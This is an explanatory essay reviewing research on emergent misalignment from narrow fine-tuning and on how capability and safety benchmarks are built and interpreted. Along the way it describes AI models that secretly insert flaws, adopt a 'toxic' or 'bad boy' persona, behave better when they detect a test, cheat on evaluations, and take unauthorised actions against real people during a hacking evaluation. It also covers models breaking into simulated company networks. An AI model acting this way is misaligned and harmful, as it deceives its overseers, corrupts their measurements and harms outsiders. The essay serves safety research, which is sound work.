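A model has to imitate many kinds of speaker to predict text from novels, forums and news reports. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training picks out one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refines it. They predict that training on an answer to a request will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

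Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant secretly puts a flaw in 50% of its answers, and an honest one makes the same mistake in 5%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so three raise the probability from 1% to about 91%. If the user asked for the flaw, both assistants would supply it and the odds wouldn't change. Training adjusts weights and doesn't literally calculate these odds, but the example shows why insecure code requested for a class might have a different effect from the same code given to an unsuspecting user.

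In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They then turned the 1,000 most promising features up and down to see which affected the model's behaviour.

The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a role to play. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other effective features respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler methods, which fits DeepMind's view that autoencoders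 are best at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of.

They also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, but the model still became broadly misaligned. This suggests that the reward strengthened some representation of bad behaviour that the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as playing a "bad boy".

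### Blocking the character during training

Researchers can also look for a character without an autoencoder, by computing a "persona vector". This is the difference between a model's internal activity when a prompt tells it to be evil and when one tells it to be kind. Narrow fine-tuning moves models along such vectors, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

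*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a similar method on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described them as cautious. Only the description changed, so any difference in the model's activity came from that description.

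For each of four topics, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions out of 5,120 dimensions, which together define a subspace. The subspaces for different topics overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where random ones would score less than 0.001, so the model represented a reckless speaker in much the same way on every topic. Nadaf recorded the shared subspace before fine-tuning any model to be misaligned, so fine-tuning could not have created it.

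During fine-tuning on bad data, Nadaf removed this subspace from the model's activity:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Here h is the activity at one token, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Removing the subspace lowered the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it only to 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the untouched model's activity made 45.4% of its answers misaligned at the highest strength that kept them coherent.

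Nadaf then applied the same projection to the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights. This prevented training from changing the weights' output along the forbidden directions, but 26.6% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

This is probably because the model's original weights can already produce activity along those directions. Suppose one part of the network adds Wx to the activity, where W is a table of weights and x is the input to that part. Training can change x by adjusting earlier parts of the network in directions that are still allowed. The old W may then turn the new x into activity in the forbidden subspace. Removing the subspace from the activity blocks this route too. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments trained different parts of the network.

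Timing also mattered, since removing the subspace from the activity of an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also reports that when other researchers penalized a bad trait's direction during training, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

The most serious problem with Nadaf's main result is that the model stopped giving bad advice on its training topic too. The projection may have kept it from learning anything bad, leaving nothing to spread. Adding the subspace to the untouched model avoids this problem, so the evidence that the subspace can produce broad misalignment is stronger than the evidence that misalignment can't spread without it. Nadaf also extracted the subspace from a model already trained as an assistant, so the experiment can't show that pre-training created the subspace.

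The original control didn't work in this model either. Nadaf's versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. A difference in the expected direction appeared in the first training step, but it was only about 7% as large as the push towards misalignment that both datasets shared.

### A new character or a damaged one?

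Fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to play characters, as well as giving the model itself a worse character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to play 100 characters and answer a moral questionnaire as each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's characters became cruder after fine-tuning, in that it gave one of the two extreme answers more often. It did so 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

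The fine-tuned models also became less consistent. Across four models, a character's repeated answers became, by one measure, an average of 75% less stable after training on insecure code and 60% less stable after training on secure code. Ordinary fine-tuning on code therefore caused much of the instability, and the insecure code made it worse. The models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

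*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character accounts for everything the AI does. This matters for safety because an AI that consistently pursues a villain's goals would be more dangerous than one that only occasionally sounds like a villain.

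If the bad character comes from pre-training, changing the pre-training data might help prevent broad misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models whose pre-training data described AI systems differently, including one with extra material about aligned AI. All of them became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. This is evidence against the idea that the character comes mainly from stories about bad AI, but the character explanation could still be right, because the models could have learned from human villains.

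### Why the broad lesson is easier

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the training data by learning to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise. The existence of a villainous character doesn't explain why the model learns something broader.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, obtained both solutions so that they could compare them. Ordinary fine-tuning produces the broad one. To get the narrow one, they added a penalty based on KL divergence, the measure of drift used in RLHF. In general, such a penalty changes the quantity that training minimizes to

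error on the bad examples + c × KL divergence from the original model

where c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the broad solution has an error of 0.50 and the narrow one 0.55. Without the penalty, training favours the broad solution. If their KL divergences are 2.0 and 0.5, and c is 0.1, the totals become 0.70 and 0.60, so training now favours the narrow one. Their success with the penalty shows that models are able to learn the narrow lesson but don't do so by default.

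They then compared the solutions on loss, which is the error on the training task, and robustness, which is how well a solution keeps working when someone disturbs it slightly. The broad solution had lower loss and was more robust.

These measurements fit singular learning theory. The broad solution has a lower error. If its robustness means that many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well, it is also simpler in the theory's sense. The theory's idealised learner would then favour the broad solution, and more of the same data wouldn't change that, unlike in the earlier example of a shortcut.

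Soligo and colleagues also found that the broad solution's direction influences the model's predictions for pre-training text more than the narrow solution's does. This connects their explanation to the one about characters, because strengthening something the model already uses may be easier than building an exception for medicine.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution without using a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate changed during training. No run was clearly better aligned than another that had learned the task about as well. On their larger sets of questions, the differences were at most about 5 points out of 100. This only weakly supports Soligo and colleagues, because all the runs may have ended up at the same solution.

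But "easier" may not mean "faster to learn". *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and reports that models learned their task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the task performance. This is more encouraging than the test by Betley and colleagues, in which the skill and the misalignment were harder to separate. If the narrow skill does come first, training settles into the broad solution later, if it continues long enough.

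### Similar questions, similar answers

Li and colleagues think researchers have made emergent misalignment sound more mysterious than it is. In their view, a fine-tuned model behaves worst on questions that resemble its training data, as one would expect from ordinary generalization.

They measured resemblance inside the model before fine-tuning it:

distance = 1 − cos(a, m)

Here a is the model's activity at the end of a test question, and m is its average activity on the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when a and m point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Li and colleagues calculated the distance for 822 questions from real users that a malicious model could answer harmfully. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and the harmfulness of the answers after fine-tuning was −0.73, so questions closer to the training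 prompts tended to get more harmful answers.

This is impressive for such a simple measure, but distance predicts the answer to any one question less well than the correlation suggests. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and for each model they reported the layer with the best correlation.

The format of the training data also made a large difference. Bad medical advice, for example, caused less misalignment when Li and colleagues rewrote it as small computer programs. Across the models and datasets they tested, rewriting the same content as code reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Superficial properties can also mislead researchers about whether they have fixed misalignment. Wang and colleagues had reversed GPT-4o's misalignment with just 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* reported a similarly fast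 recovery in other models, but traced most of it to the length of the answers. When the answers were matched for length, the models could become misaligned again.

Li and colleagues draw two conclusions against the character explanation. The first is that no single direction represents misalignment in every model. They took the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, and the medical model's misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%. Nadaf had found nearly the same direction in three misaligned models, but all three were trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions in models trained on advice.

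They also conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to a general evil character. When they told ordinary models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and harm was only −0.08, though it varied greatly from model to model. This is good evidence against a complete switch, but it doesn't rule out a bad character that appears more readily in situations like those in training.

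Distance also can't explain the result of the most important control. The secure and insecure versions of the coding data contain the same requests, so a test question is equally far from both, yet only the insecure version makes the model broadly misaligned. Distance can help predict where misalignment will appear, but not whether a dataset will cause it.

Zhang and colleagues combine these ideas, suggesting that the training answers determine how the model's behaviour changes, and the overlap between training prompts and new prompts determines how far the change carries over. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the changes on training prompts accounted for those on test prompts, compared with only 26% in the last layer.

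### Villains on the web

If a model learned its bad characters from human writing, more of that writing might bring them out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open-weight models. They found features that made the models misaligned when amplified, then searched a million web documents for text that activated those features. Many of the matching documents were about villains, domination or manipulation, and others were sarcastic.

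Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, even after the researchers cleaned them up and added a suitable user request to each. In the most successful attempt, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time, but 32% of its answers were incoherent. The researchers then had an AI model write new dialogues based on the same documents. After training on those dialogues, Gemma gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. Dialogues based on random documents produced a misalignment rate of 4.0%.

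The villainous content therefore contributed to the effect, but it wasn't enough without the right form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role rather than teaching the model a new one. A dialogue in which the assistant talks like a villain does this, but a web page about a villain may not.

They couldn't determine whether the important factor was the dialogue format or something about AI-written text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions on StackOverflow. The lowest-rated answers made the models broadly misaligned, so AI-written text isn't necessary for this effect. But the highest-rated answers also caused some misalignment, so part of the effect may have come from damage to the models' earlier safety training.

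### Predicting which data will spread

Developers can't yet use any of the three explanations to predict reliably which data will cause broad misalignment. Under the character explanation, they would ask what sort of speaker the data imply, but people can disagree about that, and it's easier to answer once they know the result. Soligo and colleagues' comparison can be made only after training a model to find each solution. Distance can be measured before training, but it doesn't depend on the answers.

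Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature can give an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the usual test detected no misalignment at that level. That test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. But the developer has to train the model before measuring the feature.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of fine-tuning can be predicted before training. Their benchmark contains more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a fault such as flattery or deception. A forecaster's score is the chance of giving a higher probability to a case where the fault increased than to a case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

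Frontier models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.45. A system built for the task scored 0.80 on models and datasets that it hadn't seen. In it, an AI model reads the dataset and rates how coherently the data pushes towards each fault, and a simple formula combines these ratings with other information, such as how often each fault usually appears. The formula relies mostly on the strongest push towards any fault, even when it is predicting a different one.

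Chen and colleagues chose this signal because of the research on personas, so its success is some evidence that the character explanation helps with prediction. The evidence isn't specific to that explanation, though, because someone who had never heard of personas might also expect data that were consistently bad in one way to cause other problems. The benchmark also measures faults with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the system's signals to remove risky examples from real training data, the models usually did better on those questions, but it was unclear whether they also did better in open-ended conversations.

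Known examples of emergent misalignment aren't a very demanding test of a theory either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 dataset files from earlier research, 41 of which reportedly cause emergent misalignment. The others are harmless controls or come from work on related effects, so someone who predicted that all harmful data would cause it would look very accurate. Researchers could create a harder test by mixing those 41 files with harmful data that don't cause it, such as the web pages about villains, and collecting forecasts before anyone trained a model.

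## How did safety tests become measures of AI progress?

Safety researchers also measure what models can do. A badly behaved model is more dangerous if it is good at breaking into computers, and many leading developers have promised to base their safeguards on measurements of particular abilities. Someone therefore has to build the tests. But a model that can find its way through an unfamiliar network and repair its own tools can use the same skills for ordinary work, so tests of dangerous abilities also tend to measure general progress in AI. People now use several of them mainly for that purpose.

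### Ability in hours of human work

Ordinary benchmarks are bad at tracking progress over many years, because weak models all score close to zero on hard ones and strong models all score close to 100% on easy ones. Few tests could give a useful score to both GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7, from 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

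The researchers, most of them at METR, collected 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These are some of them:

| Task | Time for a person |
|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
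| Make a program that tests financial trades run about 30 times faster | 8 hours |

The calculation has three steps.

1. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks while someone times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is one hour. The researchers recorded more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total, and estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.
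2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same function that turned a difference in reward scores into a probability in RLHF. When t equals h, the difference is zero and σ(0) is ½, so h is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%.

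Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of 10-minute tasks and 20% of 160-minute tasks. The point halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is 40 minutes, which is four times one length and a quarter of the other. The time horizon is therefore 40 minutes. With natural logarithms, β is 1 and the formula simplifies to h / (h + t), which gives these predictions:

| Length of task | 10 min | 20 min | 40 min | 80 min | 160 min |
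|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. The same model has an 80% time horizon of 10 minutes. In the real data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon still fails at many half-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work by itself, as people often assume. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. Tasks of the same length are also not all equally hard. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

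In the original study, time horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. They doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than any single model's horizon. If their tasks were unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would be about right.

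The researchers also had models fix problems in METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these as the people who maintained the code, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. An hour on this scale is therefore an hour of work for a competent newcomer. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as ones that were unusual or took place in a changing environment, but their performance on these improved at a similar rate.

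### Where the tasks run out

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks to 228 and re-tested 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 under the old tasks. The models hadn't changed, so a good deal of the apparent speed of progress depends on which tasks researchers include. But both sets of tasks show fast exponential growth.

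Long tasks are the main difficulty in measuring time horizons. The update has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 12 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

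To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks that it fails. If a model succeeds at everything, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results, and one of 2,000 hours fits them even better. Creating harder tasks is slow and expensive, because having five people attempt one eight-hour task takes 40 hours of work. Models have improved faster than METR has been able to create these tasks.

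The time horizon also does fairly well on the test of independence from motive. Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of rating AI by human working time to Richard Ngo, who has also tried to define alignment research. The statistics resemble those psychologists use to score exams, so safety researchers didn't invent them. But a company can show that its new model beats a rival's without timing any people, which may be why nobody had timed people on such a scale before.

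### Exams for models and their supervisors

GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, quote GPQA's creators' hope that its difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people struggle to check. In such an experiment, a non-expert might question a model that could be wrong or misleading, while researchers test whether a method of supervision helps that person reach the right answer. The questions have to be too hard for the non-expert, but experts must know the answers.

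Questions like these also make a good test of the models themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) lists a version of GPQA among the tests that the research group Epoch AI runs to track progress. The score is useful, but it isn't a result about oversight, because the model answers the questions without a supervisor.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions, chosen partly by testing candidate questions on the best models available and keeping those the models got wrong. Kwa and colleagues point out that this selection makes comparisons with people misleading. It can also exaggerate progress. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the exam consists of the 100 it missed, the model scores 0% on the exam. If its successor answers 950 of the original 1,000, including half of those 100, it scores 50%. The exam score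 rises by 50 percentage points, while the score on the full set rises only from 90% to 95%.

Developers now also advertise high scores on tests of dangerous abilities, though a safety team could report the same scores as warnings. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, alongside the model's results in mathematics and computer use.

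### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has adapted the time horizon to hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, which used ten security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

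AISI ran out of hard tasks too. It has only six that take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI imposes the limit partly so that models still fail often enough for their ability to be measured. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The measured ability therefore depends on the token limit the tester chooses.

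For harder tests, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services that a model has to attack from start to finish. The early ranges were built around a chain of security flaws for the attacker to follow and had no defenders. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. A newer version of that model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

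AISI then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range represents the network of a company that does sensitive research, with separate systems for its offices, network managers and researchers. The model had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. The range's builders did not deliberately build in a way to do this, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

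| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The success counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the times and costs and describes how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

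The models had some advantages that a real attacker might not have. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no person or AI was defending the network, and one of Windows' password protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, although they still had no login details. AISI had intended them to break in from outside first. Because of the mistake, the test partly measured what an intruder can do after getting in.

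Zero Energy gives better evidence than the older ranges that a model can do original work. A model that succeeds on a range with a planted route has found what the builders put there. Zero Energy's builders didn't know of any route, so the models discovered something new about the network.

The result is much weaker evidence about the rate of progress. It comes from a single range, which models went from never solving to always solving within a generation. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The failed prediction is also informative, because the people who build these tests know as much as anyone about what models can do in this area, and they were badly wrong about the same year's models.

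### One scale for models and tests

A test that every model fails or every model passes still says something about those models if researchers know how hard it is compared with other tests. Ho and colleagues estimate the difficulty of tests and the ability of models together, using

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the score rises with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models' scores connect those tests.

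As with the scores in a reward model, adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93% for them, so the two models look fairly similar. On an imaginary harder test, with a difficulty of 2.1 and an α of 4, it predicts 12% and 90%.

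The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scale also agrees with the time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line connecting capability to the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. For o3, whose capability is 2.51, it gives a horizon of 108 minutes, almost exactly what Kwa and colleagues had measured. A capability gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

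The two results agree even though the groups used different methods and many of the benchmarks on the common scale are short questions rather than long tasks. A model's scores on short exam questions predict how long a programming job it can handle. Evidently, models' abilities largely rise together, though nothing about neural networks obviously requires them to.

Claude models did better than expected from their capability on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than expected, while Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on different skills.

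The paper also mentions using the scale to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, as might happen if AI systems took over AI research. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of its authors. A company doesn't need to worry about AI risk to want a measure like this, so someone would probably have built one before long.

### What a safety score measures

If abilities rise together, a test meant to measure safety may only be measuring how capable a model is. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the thing it is named after. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses a definition in which a benchmark is a combination of test data and scoring methods that researchers take to represent some task or ability. Researchers have to justify that choice, because a precise score doesn't show that the benchmark represents the task or ability.

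Ren and colleagues devised a check in three steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. This sum is a model's capabilities score. (With only two benchmarks that rise together, the method would weight them equally.) The sum captured about 71% of all the variation in the scores.
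3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose five models have the same order in both rankings, except that the bottom two are swapped. The correlation is then 0.9. As a yardstick, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was about 0.68. These were some of the results, where a positive number means that more capable models got safer scores:

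| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for research on oversight | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
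| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely track general capability. A developer can improve its score on these just by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. They found it hard to tell in advance which benchmarks would have this problem. For example, ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both sound like tests of morality, but more capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, and somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests how a model behaves in adventure games.

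Calibration shows how a small difference in scoring can matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. In the simplest case of a yes-or-no outcome, three models might do as follows:

| Model | Right | Says it is | Brier score | Calibration error |
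|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% of the time | 60% sure | 0.240 | 0 |
| B | 90% of the time | 90% sure | 0.090 | 0 |
| C | 90% of the time | 99% sure | 0.098 | 0.09 |

Model C is overconfident and model A is perfectly calibrated, but C has a much better Brier score because it is right more often. Across real chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. Researchers who want to know whether a model's confidence is reliable can therefore avoid mostly measuring accuracy by using calibration error instead of the Brier score.

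More capable models were more sycophantic. The correlation was nearly the same in base models, at −0.66, so RLHF can't be the whole reason for this trend.

### How much the correlations prove

Models on the list ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. Across such a wide range, many different properties will increase together. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15, but measuring a child's height doesn't test their vocabulary. Similarly, a safety property could improve with model size and still be distinct from capability. Ren and colleagues reply, with good reason, that researchers should in that case concentrate on other problems, since larger models will probably solve this one anyway.

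A high correlation also matters less when researchers hold the model fixed. GPQA was designed to provide hard questions for experiments on oversight, which can compare two methods of supervision using the same model, with the model's own GPQA score serving only as the starting point. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep to a benchmark's intended use. They note that one set of bias questions was presented as a comparison for a harder set, but Google DeepMind still reported results on it as a sign of safety.

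The table also shows that a strong negative correlation can come from measuring capability. The weapons test consists of biology questions, and more capable models know more biology. Ren and colleagues reversed the scale so that knowing less counted as safer. They are right that tests like this aren't prone to safetywashing, because a developer can't improve the score by making the model more capable. But the score still mostly reflects capability, because the danger it measures is an ability.

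Later work has mostly strengthened the case for a common factor. Ho and colleagues used about seven times as many models, including much newer ones, and a single number still predicted most scores well. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete. AISI sees the same pattern in hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, a company may produce a model that can attack networks without training it to do so.

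Researchers would probably have found the common factor without an alignment motive, since Ren and colleagues mention others who were applying principal component analysis to benchmarks at the same time. Checking which safety tests measure something other than that factor was a more distinctive contribution of alignment research, because people who only want capable models have no reason to do it.

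Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research on machine learning safety. Their results do show that clever verbal arguments poorly predict what a benchmark measures. But these benchmarks don't test most of what concerns theorists who worry about models outwitting their supervisors, so a correlation between existing scores can't show that those theorists are wrong.

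### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests are also less reliable when a model can detect them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, behaved worse when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 8% of the time with real users and in tests it fails to detect, but never in tests it detects. If it detects 90% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8%. If its successor detects every test but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate falls to zero without users being any safer.

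Hiding the signs of a test can be difficult. In one experiment, AISI put an open-source agent into a sealed environment and tried to remove clues about where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, identified one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Tests of ability are less distorted when a model recognizes that it is being tested. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has at least the ability to do that, whether or not it thinks the network is real. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the model might have needed more time or might have failed on purpose. A model could therefore look less dangerous than it is on both kinds of test, but only a test of ability can prove that it is dangerous regardless of whether it recognizes the test.

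Cheating is the main exception, because a model that cheats can pass without having the ability being tested. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. METR's evaluators use language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, then check those runs themselves and correct the scores. A time horizon therefore depends partly on how well people can spot cheating, which gets harder as models improve.

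Tests of ability can also reveal behaviour that nobody meant to test. During a routine evaluation of hacking skills in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack a target through its software suppliers. AISI learned something about how a model behaves outside a simulation, but the agents had acted against people who hadn't agreed to take part.

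### The value of measuring ability

Some people would reply to Ren and colleagues that a measure of capability is itself useful for safety. Kwa and colleagues make this case, calling reliable benchmarks a foundation for managing the risks from AI. A developer that promises to add safeguards before its models gain certain abilities needs to know when they gain them. A test can serve this purpose even though it also tracks general ability.

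In response to Zero Energy, for example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. People responsible for networks could act on this advice without knowing anything about how GPT-6.2 Astra works inside.

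This reply is right about safety, but it doesn't answer Ren and colleagues' criticism of the benchmarks. It is useful to know that a model has become more dangerous or more truthful, but calling a rise in general ability an improvement in truthfulness misinforms people about both. A better approach is to use capability as a baseline. If a model's capability predicts a score of 85% on an honesty test and it scores 70%, the 15-point shortfall is worth investigating.

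These measurements describe regular patterns but don't yet explain them. For example, nobody has fully explained why longer tasks are harder for models. A model's 50% horizon is four to six times as long as its 80% horizon. If the model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, which is the simplest hypothesis, the ratio would be only about 3.1 (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Success therefore falls more slowly with length than this hypothesis predicts, perhaps because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. GPT-5's results also suggest such differences, since it always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third.

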